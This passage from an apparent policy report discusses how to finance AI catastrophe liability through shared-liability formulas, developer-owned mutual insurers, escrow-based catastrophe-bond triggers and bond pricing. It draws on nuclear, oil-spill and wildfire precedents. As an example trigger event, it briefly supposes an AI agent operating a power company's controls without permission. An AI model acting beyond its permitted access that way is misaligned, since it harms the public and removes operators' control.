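The formula for dividing the cost is a bigger weakness. It would estimate each developer's riskiness from quantities that mostly measure size, such as computing power, parameter count and AI revenue. A developer's share would therefore rise with its success, and it could reduce that share by shrinking but not by adding safeguards. A safety score like Reti and Weil's would work as well in this plan as in a bond.

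The plan also depends on courts, and Friedman concedes that developers would have little to fear from one another's failures if courts rarely held any of them liable. A disaster that bankrupted one developer might also leave the others short of cash, because investors would probably sell shares in all of them. A catastrophe bond could help by paying out before the rivals had to pay. In the example, the bond's $500 million would cover only a fortieth of the $20 billion they owe, so they would still have almost as much reason to watch one another.

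### Insurance that the developers own

Developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes one that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research. The paper argues that lawsuits usually end without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

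The Philadelphia Contributionship, America's first fire insurance mutual, faced a similar problem when Benjamin Franklin founded it in 1752. The city's wooden houses stood close together, so one careless owner could burn down a street. According to Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, the mutual encouraged people to build in brick, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment. But developers can't check a rival's safeguards as easily as homeowners could see whether a neighbour's house was brick.

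Unlike bond investors, a mutual can send inspectors before it agrees to insure a model, refuse cover if a developer ignores their advice, and change a member's premium when that member's risk changes. Its members also choose the board, so they can act together against a reckless member. A mutual is closer to a reinsurer in the same group as the insurer it covers, for which Doherty and Smetters found monitoring cheap enough to be worthwhile. Trout found that mutuals account for nearly all of the most prominent cases in which insurers successfully acted as safety regulators.

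A mutual with five members can't spread much risk. If one caused a $10 billion loss, the other four would have to supply most of the money, so the mutual would still need outside capital. It could raise some by sponsoring a catastrophe bond. If it insured every major developer, its losses would be close to the industry's total, and a bond based on that total would have little basis risk. The mutual would decide what each member paid, and investors wouldn't have to judge five separate developers. This seems a better use of an index than having five developers share a bond directly, provided all five join.

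Developers may not all join a mutual voluntarily. A large developer could instead use a captive, an insurer it owns, which would have little power to restrain it. Trout therefore recommends a law requiring each leading developer to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover without using a captive. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly. Trout has since become a research fellow at a company that insures AI risks, but notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that the company didn't fund the research.

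A mutual's interests can also differ from the public's. Under negligence law, if one member adopts an expensive new safeguard, the other members may look careless for not having it, and the mutual pays the claims against them. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer would then want every member to meet the existing standard but might resist raising it. Strict liability would remove this problem, because industry practice would no longer affect who pays.

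### The nuclear industry's shared pool

American nuclear operators have had a form of shared liability since 1975, when Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident costs more than the responsible operator's own insurance covers, all operators contribute to a second layer. They pay only after an accident, as developers would under Friedman's plan.

The pool didn't make operators watch one another closely enough to prevent the Three Mile Island accident four years later. Operators created a mutual and an effective system of self-regulation only after the accident. Trout concludes that making an industry collectively liable may not be enough, and emphasises that members of a mutual pay premiums in advance.

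The amounts may also have been too small to change operators' behavior. In 1979, the pool could charge operators at most $5 million per reactor for an accident. The first layer of insurance covered the claims from Three Mile Island, so the pool never had to collect anything. This is weak evidence that Friedman's plan would fail, because that plan could cost each rival billions of dollars. The early nuclear pool is more relevant to a $6 million share of a coupon, and it suggests that such a share would have little effect.

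After the accident, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and shares good practice. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. According to Trout, when one company's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored INPO's warnings, INPO sent the warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to both executives' removal.

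Nobody can say how much of this improvement came from shared insurance. The accident had frightened the operators, and the regulator could revoke their licences and threaten stricter rules. Commercial insurers had been inspecting plants before the accident, so advance premiums and inspections weren't enough by themselves. Unlike AI developers, most operators were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they lost almost nothing by teaching another operator to run its plant safely.

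### When rivals would watch one another

A developer will pay to monitor a rival only if

chance that the rival listens × fall in the chance of a catastrophe × the developer's share of the loss > cost of monitoring

Suppose monitoring costs $20 million a year, and a rival has an even chance of listening, which would cut its risk by one point. Under the earlier example of Friedman's plan, monitoring is worth $25 million a year to each developer, so even one acting alone would do it. Under the shared bond, the $6 million coupon saving replaces the last two terms, so monitoring is worth only $3 million a year to each developer. The four rivals together would gain $12 million, which is still less than the cost.

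Even when monitoring is worthwhile, each developer would prefer that another pay for it. A mutual insurer solves this by charging all its members for one team of inspectors. A developer is also more likely to listen to the insurer than to a rival, because the insurer can raise its premium or withdraw its cover. A rival can only complain, and its complaints would be hard to trust because developers compete to release the most capable models, so it profits from delaying another developer's model even if that model is safe.

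Antitrust law restricts what rivals can agree about a dangerous model. American courts judge many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly survive this test, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Sharing a method for detecting misuse would probably be easy to defend. An agreement to postpone new models might matter most, but it would be much harder to defend because it would limit what customers can buy. A developer's lawyers might advise against any such agreement unless Congress passed an exemption. That exemption should cover decisions about safety but not prices, and a regulator should be able to see what the developers have agreed.

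Even when monitoring is legal, secrecy makes it difficult. To judge a rival's safeguards, a developer might need to see how the rival trains its models, which the rival wants to hide most. Inspectors employed by the mutual could examine the training in confidence and give the other members only a score. Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done, but engineers who returned to a competing company would bring along some of what they had learned. The mutual should hire its own inspectors and bar them from working for a member for a year or two after they leave.

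Developers with a shared reputation might also help one another hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the company that had built the reactor, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both. Trout recounts that they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Members of an AI mutual would have the same reason to keep an incident quiet, and a private settlement could also keep the incident's losses out of the index. The bond contract should therefore require the mutual to send its incident reports to the expert panel, even when members settle privately.

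## Locking the money first and releasing it after a court ruling

In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil suggest locking a bond's collateral after a measured event and releasing it if a court finds the developer liable. A measurement can identify an AI disaster within days but is often wrong, so the release waits for a court's careful judgment, which may take years. They outline this in one sentence, so the bond's designer has to supply most of the terms.

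For the example bond, the sequence might run as follows:

1. A monitoring firm detects a technical failure that the contract lists, such as an AI agent operating a power company's controls without permission.
2. The trustee moves the $500 million of collateral into escrow, an account that neither the developer nor the investors can draw on.
3. Victims sue, and a court rules that the developer is liable.
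4. The escrow agent pays out the money.

### The missing terms

Someone has to declare that the failure has happened, and both parties to the bond have a financial interest in the decision. A developer whose bond is about to mature gains from a lock, because it keeps $500 million of cover in place while the cost of the disaster is still unknown. Investors want their money back on time. The expert panel proposed earlier could decide, using data from outside the developer's systems.

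The panel can apply a lower standard for locking the money than for paying it out. By the earlier estimate, each year of delay costs investors $40 million to $60 million, so a wrongful payout of $500 million costs them about as much as ten years of wrongful delay. A credible case that the developer's model was involved should be enough for a lock, provided the panel decides within 30 days.

The phrase "specified technical failures" in Reti and Weil's outline is too narrow, because it excludes cases where a model works as designed but helps someone build a weapon. The blackout trigger's measure of harm, 2 million customers without power for 48 hours, would make a better first stage. The panel would need to see only a credible link between the blackout and the model.

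A second catastrophe could happen while the money is in escrow. If the lock began in the bond's first year and the escrow covered only the first event, the developer would pay two more years of coupons for cover it couldn't use. Since the first lock may end without a payout, the locked money should remain available for later events within the term.

Investors also need some return while they wait. Industry-loss bonds with an uncertain outcome typically pay 2.5–3% a year, and at that rate the developer would owe investors $12.5 million to $15 million a year. A developer facing billions of dollars of claims might be unable to pay even that, so it could deposit two or three years' worth of payments when it sells the bond.

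If the contract requires "court confirmation of liability" and is read literally, the money would stay locked after a settlement. Defendants usually settle without admitting liability, so no court would confirm it. The contract should therefore count a reviewed settlement as confirmation, as it would under a court-judgment trigger.

There may be no lawsuit if the victims don't know that an AI was involved or if each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing its preliminary finding and inviting claims.

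In case the developer goes bankrupt, the escrow agreement should name the victims as beneficiaries from the start and, like a court-judgment trigger, accept the bankruptcy court's estimate of their claims.

### What escrow changes

A catastrophe bond's collateral already sits in a trust account that the sponsor's creditors can't reach, so putting it in escrow just moves the same Treasury bills to another account. The move does keep them available after the bond's planned end and reserve them for victims, but an ordinary extension clause and a named payee would do the same.

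Victims would wait as long for a ruling as they would under a court-judgment trigger, and then wait again while somebody divided the money. Dividing the money took months for the pandemic bonds, which had only 64 countries to pay. A blackout could have tens of thousands of victims, and nobody would have a list of them.

Most of that work remains after a single ruling. Suppose the family of a patient who died in the blackout wins $5 million in the first case to finish. The court has found the developer liable only to that family. If the escrow agent then released the whole $500 million, somebody would have to value the claims of everyone still waiting for a trial. If the agent instead paid each winner in full, the money might run out before the later cases finished.

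Under the Price-Anderson Act, an American nuclear law, a federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among claims before payouts can exceed 15% of the available funds, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A similar rule for the example bond would apply once victims had received $75 million.

### Fewer false payouts, more missed catastrophes

The earlier measurement detected 70% of covered catastrophes and gave a false alarm in 1% of the years without one. Suppose courts later confirm liability for 80% of the catastrophes that lock the money and for 2% of the false alarms. The table shows the average result over 10,000 years of cover.

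| | Years | Money locked | Court confirms liability | Money returned to investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a covered catastrophe | 200 | 140 | 112 | 28 |
| Without one | 9,800 | 98 | 2 | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 238 | 114 | 124 |

The bond pays in 1.14% of years, and investors' expected loss is $5.7 million a year. Less than 2% of payouts are false, compared with 41% when the measurement alone triggers payment. But the bond covers only 56% of catastrophes, and investors get the money back after 52% of locks.

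The 56% figure may be too high. If victims won only 41% of their cases, as in the earlier blackout example, the bond would cover 29% of catastrophes.

The court stage is most useful when the measurement is poor. At the 10% false-alarm rate considered earlier, adding a court would cut the expected loss from $56 million a year to $6.6 million. But the money would go into escrow in about 11% of years, and nearly nine in ten of those locks would be false alarms. A designer could accept such a measurement only if false alarms were resolved quickly.

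Requiring the money to be locked first mainly reduces cover compared with a trigger based on a court judgment alone. If courts confirmed liability for 80% of all covered catastrophes, whether or not the measurement detected them, a court judgment alone would trigger payouts after 160 of the 200. Requiring a lock as well would eliminate 48 of those payouts, and it would prevent few false ones because courts already reject most unfounded claims.

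The remedy is to let a lock hold the collateral without making the lock a condition of payment. A filed claim plus a preliminary finding by the panel, the extension rule suggested for court-judgment triggers, should also be enough to hold the collateral when the measurement never reached its threshold. The expected loss would rise to about $8.1 million a year, because investors would also cover catastrophes that the measurement missed.

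Reinsurers have long used contracts with two conditions. Many industry loss warranties pay only if the industry's total losses pass a high threshold and the buyer has lost money too. The parties usually set the threshold for the buyer's own loss very low, so the buyer must show a real loss but is seldom denied a payout because that loss was too small.

An AI bond could copy this by paying out after any court finding of liability for the event, however small the award. The payout would then have to depend on the size of the proven losses. If it were all-or-nothing, a developer could lose a $10,000 lawsuit on purpose and release $500 million.

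### Paying some of the money at once

Escrow helps victims more if it releases part of the money before the ruling. Suppose the bond pays victims 20% of its collateral, or $100 million, when the money is locked, and the rest after a ruling. False alarms occur in 0.98% of years, so advances paid on them would cost investors about $1 million a year on average. Advances after real catastrophes that courts don't confirm would add about $0.3 million a year.

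The expected loss would rise from $5.7 million to $6.9 million. At the earlier coupon of six times the expected loss, the developer would pay about $7.4 million more a year. The true cost might be lower, because some false alarms would have no victims to compensate. For example, no one was hospitalized as a result of the government-ordered withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026.

A $100 million advance would come to $50 each if it were divided equally among 2 million customers. The same amount would provide $5,000 to each of 20,000 households with urgent costs, such as funerals, medical care or somewhere else to live. The contract should therefore limit the advance to such costs and leave business losses for later.

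Insurers made this distinction after the Three Mile Island accident. The governor of Pennsylvania had advised pregnant women and families with preschool children to leave if they lived within five miles of the reactor. The insurers opened a local office and paid these households for an estimated five days away, then twice paid for three more days. A person alone in a motel received $50 a day, and an adult staying with relatives received $30. By June 21, 1979, less than three months after the accident, the insurers had paid $1.2 million on 3,142 claims, or about $380 each.

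Claimants didn't have to prove fault, or even that radiation had reached their house. Their address and the make-up of their household were enough. The pool that insures American reactors still plans to handle claims in a similar way. Evacuees would prove that they live or work in the evacuation zone with a driver's licence, a utility bill or a pay stub. They wouldn't need a lawyer (American Nuclear Insurers, 2019). The pool could advance costs such as food, lodging, transport, lost wages and emergency medical treatment, according to its earlier guidance (American Nuclear Insurers, 2017).

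Businesses near Three Mile Island waited longer for payment. At a hearing in May, a federal magistrate asked the insurers to hold back on paying claims for lost trade. By late June, businesses including restaurants, motels and a candy maker had filed 65 such claims, and the insurers had paid none. Courts will probably take an interest in early payments from an AI bond too, especially if large ones might leave less money for people who are suing.

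### When hundreds of thousands claim

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010 tested advances on a much larger scale. BP set aside $20 billion for economic claims, Courthouse News reported, and the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, the fund that paid them. BDO Consulting's *Independent Evaluation of the Gulf Coast Claims Facility* (2012), an official review, describes how the facility worked.

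From August 23, 2010, people and businesses could claim an emergency advance for up to six months of losses. They needed less proof than the fund would later demand and kept their right to sue. BP (2011) noted that the advances could include future losses.

The fund sorted claimants by type of business and by whether they had lost income inside or outside a "zone of impact". If a claimant qualified on both criteria, the fund assumed that the spill had caused the loss and paid the claimant at least $1,000.

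An AI bond could use the same shortcut once the panel had identified the event. For a blackout, the two tests might be whether the loss was of an eligible type and whether the claimant's address had lost power. Nobody would need to show separately that the AI had cut power to a particular freezer or ventilator.

The fund promised to assess most claims within 24 hours and to authorise payment within another 24. Feinberg acknowledged within weeks that it had missed those targets. More than 475,000 claims arrived by the end of November, and two of the contractors at times had over 3,400 people working on claims. By February 2011, the fund had paid more than $2.5 billion in emergency advances to more than 169,000 claimants, an average of about $15,000 each. These payments came more than three years before a judge ruled on BP's negligence.

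The fund also made mistakes, and claimants could not appeal against an emergency decision. The Department of Justice's *Audit of Gulf Coast Claims Facility Results in $64 Million* announced extra payments to about 7,300 people and businesses that the fund had wrongly refused or underpaid. An AI bond should set aside money for corrections before it pays the last claim.

BP's position was simpler than an AI developer's would be. Federal law made BP a responsible party for the spill, so nobody had to establish whose oil it was. BP also spent its own money, whereas the money in an AI bond would come from investors, and a court might later find that the developer's model played no part in the disaster.

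### Getting an advance back

If the court finds the developer liable, the administrator can subtract the advance from the final payment, so nobody has to repay anything. BP's fund did this with most later payments. After Three Mile Island, insurers asked families who claimed lost wages to account for their advances. On 77 of 529 wage claims, the insurers paid nothing more because the advance seemed to have covered the loss already.

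If the court finds the developer not liable, investors will want the $100 million back, but victims are a poor source of repayment. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers asked evacuees to return unspent money. The NRC records that the insurers got back several thousand dollars, less than 1% of the amount advanced. Most victims of a blackout would have spent the money too, and pursuing them in court would be cruel. The contract should let investors reclaim advances from victims only in cases of fraud.

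The developer is a better source. A developer that a court has cleared owes no damages, so it will probably be solvent when repayment falls due. On the table's figures, repayment would fall due in 1.24% of years, so a promise to repay $100 million would cost the developer about $1.2 million a year on average. That is far less than the $7.4 million in extra coupons it would pay if investors bore the loss.

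Even an innocent developer might be unable to keep this promise, because the disaster could ruin it by driving away its customers. Investors would therefore bear the developer's credit risk, which they normally avoid with catastrophe bonds. A bank guarantee for the $100 million would protect them, for a fee.

Victims who accept the advance should keep their right to sue. BP's fund later offered anyone who had received an emergency or interim payment another $5,000, or $25,000 for a business, without further paperwork. In return, they had to promise not to sue BP or anyone else who might be liable. Such an offer closes claims quickly, but it is most tempting to people who need cash at once, whatever their claims are worth.

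### Using a panel or an administrator in place of the court

An arbitration panel, rather than a court, could decide whether the bond pays out. The developer and the SPV would agree in the contract to accept the panel's ruling. Victims could still sue because they would not be parties to that contract. The panel would rule on whether the developer's model had contributed materially to the disaster, leaving negligence to the courts.

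With this change, the bond could also pay victims of a disaster that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. If the panel confirmed 90% of the catastrophes that locked the money and 5% of the false alarms, the bond would cover 63% of catastrophes instead of 56%, and its expected loss would be $6.5 million a year. It could also pay within a year.

Cal Phoenix Re, PG&E's wildfire bond, shows that a finding on cause can determine whether a bond pays out without a trial. Artemis explained that the bond did not use a parametric trigger because the timing and extent of a fire may be easy to measure, but liability for it is not.

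Brokers heavily marked down PG&E's wildfire catastrophe bond almost as soon as the Camp Fire broke out in November 2018, although the authorities might need more than a year to assign liability, according to Artemis' *PG&E's wildfire cat bond marked down for loss, traded at distressed price*. In May 2019, state investigators found that PG&E's transmission lines had caused the fire, and Artemis' *Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)* reported that investors now expected to lose everything.

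The finding on cause took six months and left little else to dispute, because California holds utilities strictly liable for damage they cause. But an AI developer sued for negligence could admit that its model caused a blackout and still win. A finding on cause is therefore a good substitute for a court ruling only if the contract makes the payout depend on cause.

The panel would still need somebody to value thousands of individual claims. For example, after the Eaton Fire destroyed much of Altadena, near Los Angeles, in January 2025, Southern California Edison opened a compensation program that October without waiting for a court. The utility, which victims are suing, reported making the first payment 45 days later (Southern California Edison, 2025).

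Dixon (2026) reports in *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* that Edison's compensation program took an average of 36 days to make an offer once a claim was substantially complete. By October 1, 2026, it had received 5,000 claims and made 2,900 offers, and claimants had accepted about 80% of those offers. For a destroyed home, Edison paid an average of just over $850,000 on top of the owner's insurance. About 60% of claims did not involve a lawyer. After two earlier fires that Edison's equipment caused, the parties needed more than two years just to agree on how to mediate.

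Most victims have nevertheless not applied. Dixon estimates that owners had filed claims for only a quarter of the nearly 6,000 properties with a destroyed building. Tens of thousands of parties were suing instead, and the first trial was due in January 2027. Some people who looked at the early offers thought a lawsuit would bring more for rebuilding or distress. Bloomberg Government's *Edison to Open LA Fire Compensation Applications by Thanksgiving* (2025) had warned that faster payments might also be lower. Fear of losing the right to sue is a poor explanation, since Southern California Edison (2026) states that people do not waive any rights by filing a claim or receiving an offer.

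An administrator for an AI bond would therefore have to keep money back for people who preferred to sue. If it expected valid claims of $2 billion and paid early claimants in full, the first quarter of the claims would use up the $500 million. It could instead pay 25 cents for each dollar of accepted loss and reserve the same share for everyone else. Even very large funds can run short. The California Wildfire Fund (2025), which helps the state's utilities pay wildfire claims, warned that the Eaton Fire could exhaust its money if Edison proved liable.

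Victims who accepted this partial payment should give up only the part of their claim that the bond had paid, so they could still sue the developer for the other 75 cents. The developer's liability would then fall by one dollar for each dollar paid to them from escrow, and other companies that contributed to the disaster would gain no protection from a bond they had not paid for.

### When the lock should end

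Of the 124 locks in the table that end with money returned, 96 are false alarms, so the contract should include a way to identify them early. The panel could review each lock after 90 days and release the collateral if it no longer saw a credible link to the developer's model. A 90-day delay past maturity would cost investors $10 million to $15 million, compared with $160 million to $240 million if they had to wait four years for a court to dismiss the case.

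If the link still looks credible, the collateral should stay in escrow until victims have had time to sue. Many American states allow two or three years for injury claims. With a shorter deadline, investors would get the collateral back while victims could still bring valid claims. If nobody files before the time to sue runs out, the collateral should go back to investors.

For lawsuits already under way, the contract needs a final date, such as the ten-year limit suggested for court-judgment triggers. An escrow can't wait for every case to end, since litigation over Three Mile Island lasted until 2003, 24 years after the accident. Investors would gain from delays if the money automatically went back to them on the final date, and the victims' lawyers would have a reason to stall if it automatically went to their clients. Neither side would gain much by waiting if the payout were based on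 the claims reviewer's estimate of the likely awards.

Investors could get some of their money back before that date. Each year the reviewer could estimate the most the unresolved claims might cost the bond and release the rest of the money. If victims had received $300 million and the remaining claims could cost the bond no more than $80 million, investors would get $120 million back.

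## Pricing the bond and comparing the triggers on the same events

Investors charge for every term in the contract, including the wording that links an AI to a loss and the number of years their money may stay locked up. To price a trigger, they first estimate the expected loss, which for the example bond equals the yearly chance of a payout. They then multiply that estimate by a figure that reflects how unsure they are of it and how badly timed the loss would be.

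### From expected loss to coupon

In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

The coupon of 10–14% a year used in earlier sections comes from an expected loss of 2% of the collateral and a risk multiple of 4 to 6. The price is very sensitive to the true probability of a catastrophe, which Reti and Weil describe as highly uncertain. With a multiple of five, the coupon is 6% if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, 12% if it is 2%, and 24% if it is 4%.

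The catastrophe bond market usually calculates a multiple by dividing the whole coupon by the expected loss. By that method, Reti and Weil's coupon is five to seven times the expected loss, rather than four to six. They cite past multiples of roughly 2–5 from Artemis. If those figures already include the expected loss, adding it again makes the coupon two percentage points too high, which is $10 million a year on the example bond.

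Cyber bonds are the closest comparison that has real prices. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports the multiples that the rating agency AM Best calculated for two insurers that returned to the market in late 2025.

| Bond | Coupon as a multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|
| Beazley, cyber, 2024 | 10.5–11.3 |
| Beazley, cyber, late 2025 | 5.1–8.5 |
| Chubb, cyber, earlier bond | 6.7 |
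| Chubb, cyber, late 2025 | 5.4 |
| Property catastrophe bonds, 2025 average | 2.97 |
| AI bond, as Reti and Weil propose | 5–7 |

Investors in Beazley's late 2025 cyber bond accepted a lower coupon for more risk. According to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*, Beazley's earlier bonds had an average expected loss of 1.15% and a coupon of 12.25%, while the new one had an expected loss of 1.39% and a coupon of 8.83%. Executives at Gallagher Securities, which arranges such bonds, concluded that investors no longer charged extra for novelty. Artemis was less sure, because new cyber bonds still paid an average of 6.49 times expected loss, compared with 2.44 times across the whole market.

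AM Best thinks the extra charge for novelty has shrunk but may not have disappeared. It also suggests that Beazley and Chubb got better prices because they had explained their portfolios and models to investors, and that new sponsors might pay more. An AI developer would be a new sponsor with a new risk and no established model, so Beazley's earlier bonds seem a better guide to its price. At their average of 10.7 times expected loss, the example bond's coupon would be 21.4%, or $107 million a year.

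The type of trigger can also change the multiple. Artemis' *Cat bond returns per-unit of risk diverge as industry-index deals slide lower* reports that bonds with index triggers have tended to pay lower multiples than other bonds, particularly indemnity bonds. An AI index bond probably wouldn't get that discount at first, because investors would have no published totals to judge the index by, whereas they have decades of them for hurricanes.

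A proportional payout lowers the price more reliably. Matterhorn Re, the cyber bond with a $9 billion attachment point, runs out of collateral when industry losses reach $11.5 billion, according to Artemis' *Cyber has potential to become the cat bond market’s third ‘peak peril’*. A loss between those figures costs investors only part of their money, so the bond's expected loss was about half a percentage point below its chance of paying anything. At a price of six times expected loss, that half point saves the bond's sponsor about $15 million a year on $500 million of collateral.

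Market conditions currently favour sponsors. In March, AM Best's *Catastrophe Bond Market Growth Accelerates, As Loss Multipliers Compress* (2026) forecast that the catastrophe bond market would keep growing, perhaps more slowly, as some investors took profits. Sponsors issued a record $17.3 billion of property catastrophe bonds in the first half of 2026. The supply of capital for property catastrophe reinsurance exceeded demand by an estimated 25% or more at mid-year, according to AM Best's *Record-breaking Catastrophe Bond Issuance in First Half of 2026* (2026).

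Plentiful capital also makes ordinary reinsurance cheap, so insurers need bonds less. Evans reported in September that no new cyber bonds had appeared in the standard format because of conditions in the wider insurance market, not because investors lacked interest. Developers may have fewer alternatives to bonds, because many insurers are excluding AI. But the prices developers would pay today could rise quickly after a bad hurricane season.

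### How much cover the money would buy

Reti and Weil estimate that five developers could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They find a premium of about $10 million per developer plausible, because developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. The $50 million total would pay a 14% coupon on about $350 million of collateral, or a 10% coupon on $500 million. Reti and Weil call this range a floor, and think that regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

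The estimate holds the premium fixed, so the cover shrinks if investors become more worried and demand a higher coupon. At a coupon of 21.4%, the $50 million premium would buy only $234 million of cover. A single developer paying $10 million at 12% would get about $83 million of cover, far less than the $2 billion liability in the earlier examples.

The first cyber bonds were also small. In December 2023, Swiss Re obtained $50 million of cover, Beazley $140 million and Chubb $150 million, according to Geneva Association (2026). Beazley followed with $160 million and $210 million in 2024, then $300 million in late 2025, the largest cyber bond so far. At the end of 2025, cyber bonds in the standard format provided a total of $1.235 billion of cover.

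A $500 million AI bond would therefore be two thirds larger than any cyber bond. A first issue of $50 million to $100 million seems more realistic. Beazley and Chubb began with two-year terms, and Beazley later moved to three. A short term would suit AI because investors could reconsider the price as models changed. However, a court-judgment trigger would still need a long extension period.

### How uncertainty raises the yield

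In the model behind the earlier proposal for AI risk bonds, the yield rises with the chance of a payout. The model places every possible effect of an AI system on a scale from very harmful to very beneficial. Investors don't know which effect will occur, so they assign probabilities that follow a bell curve. The trigger is a point on the harmful side of the scale, and the chance of a payout is the area under the curve beyond that point.

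A developer can lower the yield by choosing a trigger that is harder to meet. It can also make the system safer on average, which moves the whole curve away from the trigger, or help investors understand the system, which narrows the curve. Narrowing the curve lowers the yield only if investors expect the average effect to be better than the trigger point, which is true of almost anyone who would buy the bond.

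How well investors understand the system could greatly affect the yield they demand. In an invented example, a safe asset returns 4%, and investors demand about 12 percentage points more for a bond with a 2% chance of a payout that would lose them everything. If they become less certain about the system, so that the curve of possible effects is 25% wider with the same average, the chance of a payout rises to 4.3% and the extra yield rises to about 32 points. Once the chance of a payout passes 7.4%, no yield is high enough to attract these investors.

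Those results are extreme because each investor in the model puts all its money into either the safe asset or the bond. Real funds would hold a small amount of an AI bond among many other investments, so they would fear losing it much less. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it fits AM Best's suggestion that Beazley and Chubb were partly rewarded for openness. It also means that investors may pay a developer for a convincing explanation as well as for a safer model, so they need outside evaluators to check the explanation.

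### When technology shares fall too

Many investors buy catastrophe bonds because hurricanes don't depend on the stock market. But Reti and Weil expect that an event large enough to trigger an AI catastrophe bond would also make AI shares fall sharply, so investors would lose money on both at once.

The fall could hurt even investors who avoid technology funds. Trout and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the leading AI-related companies had accounted for roughly three quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch. They also note that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money. Destroyed property and lost lives made up only $56 billion of that, and fear and lost business accounted for much of the rest. An AI disaster could likewise cost shareholders far more than the people directly affected.

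Investors disagree about how much this matters for cyber bonds. Pain found investors cautious, because one incident could hit many companies and reduce the prices of many assets, but the investment manager Man Group sees cyber as a way to diversify. More than 70% of catastrophe bond exposure is tied to American wind and more than 45% to American earthquakes, with some bonds covering both. Adding an AI bond would diversify a fund full of hurricane bonds, but the pension funds that invest in that fund probably own plenty of technology shares.

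The same fund might also hold cyber bonds, which an AI-run attack could trigger. In July 2026, Man Group argued that existing cyber bonds should withstand the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* (2026). It reasoned that these bonds have high attachment points and cover single events, so many smaller attacks would not add up to a payout. An AI bond with a low threshold or a loose rule for grouping losses would lack that protection.

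Investors have bought other bonds on man-made disasters that could also hurt financial markets. Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, issued the first bond devoted to terrorism in 2019, and a French one followed in 2024, according to AXA IM Alts. In 2003, bonds had already covered the cancellation of the 2006 football World Cup, with terrorism as the main risk. But an AI catastrophe might make investors doubt the market's most valuable companies, which a terrorist attack doesn't usually do.

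Reti and Weil suggest that investors could collect the coupon while betting against technology shares, but a full hedge would be expensive. If a fund holds $10 million of the example bond and expects AI shares to fall 30% in a catastrophe, it must borrow and sell about $33 million of shares to recover its $10 million. If the shares instead rise 20% in a year, the fund loses $6.7 million on the hedge, more than five times its $1.2 million coupon. Options that pay only in a crash would limit the loss, but the fund would have to keep buying them.

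The trigger also affects how well the hedge works. With a parametric trigger, investors could lose their principal in an outage that barely moved share prices, so the hedge would pay little or nothing. With a court-judgment trigger, shares might fall and recover years before anyone knew whether the bond would pay. The fund would have to decide when to take its profit on the shares without knowing its loss on the bond.

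### Using scenarios in place of a loss history

Hurricane modellers can check their work against a century of storms. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that AI insurers and bond investors could start instead with imagined disasters, like those in the terrorism programme's annual exercise. Each insurer in that exercise works out its total loss, how much of it would fall within its deductible, and how much the government would pay. An outside firm then adds up the results and removes the insurers' names.

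Much of the exercise's value comes from how many insurers take part. Since 2017 the Treasury has required all but small insurers to participate, and at least 90% respond. By one estimate, more than 700 insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise by the insurance market Lloyd's. Insurers have estimated that one imagined attack on nuclear power plants would cost more than $240 billion. Trout and colleagues recommend adding AI scenarios to the programme and having Lloyd's and the British regulator commission some as well.

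A bond's price depends on how likely a disaster is as well as how much it would cost. Cost estimates don't include that probability, so forecasters would have to supply it. The table shows how investors might combine cost and probability, using invented figures and the $1 billion damage threshold from the draft definition.

| Scenario | Forecasters' yearly chance | Share of insurers who expect losses above $1 billion | Contribution to expected loss |
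|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack the power grid | 1.0% | 90% | 0.9% |
| A model helps someone release a pathogen | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| A faulty agent freezes card payments | 2.0% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Total | | | 1.9% |

At six times expected loss, the coupon would be 11.4%. This still depends on guesswork, since doubling the forecasters' figures would double the coupon. But the guesses are separate, so an investor who disagrees with the total can see whether the disagreement is about the grid, the pathogen or the payment system.

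The share of insurers is also a crude substitute for a probability. The modelling firm Moody's is developing a tool that assigns losses in the terrorism exercise, and if most insurers used it, their 700 answers might amount to a single estimate. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that one AI disaster might set off others and cause far more damage than any single scenario describes. Investors would probably add a margin for both problems, and for disasters that nobody thought to include.

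An incident database could supply some evidence on frequency. CSIS considers its proposed federal database the cheapest of its four recommendations. It also considers it the one the others depend on, because pricing needs data on how often losses happen and how large they are. The database would mostly record small incidents, but it could show whether, for example, break-ins by AI agents were becoming more common. Forecasters could then adjust their estimate of the chance of the grid scenario.

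### Five events under four triggers

Scenarios can test a bond's trigger as well as price the bond. The comparison below uses four versions of the example bond, without most of the fixes suggested in earlier sections. Each has $500 million of collateral and pays all of it or nothing.

| Trigger | What releases the money | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Awards and reviewed settlements from one event reach $1 billion | The developer, which must use it to pay victims |
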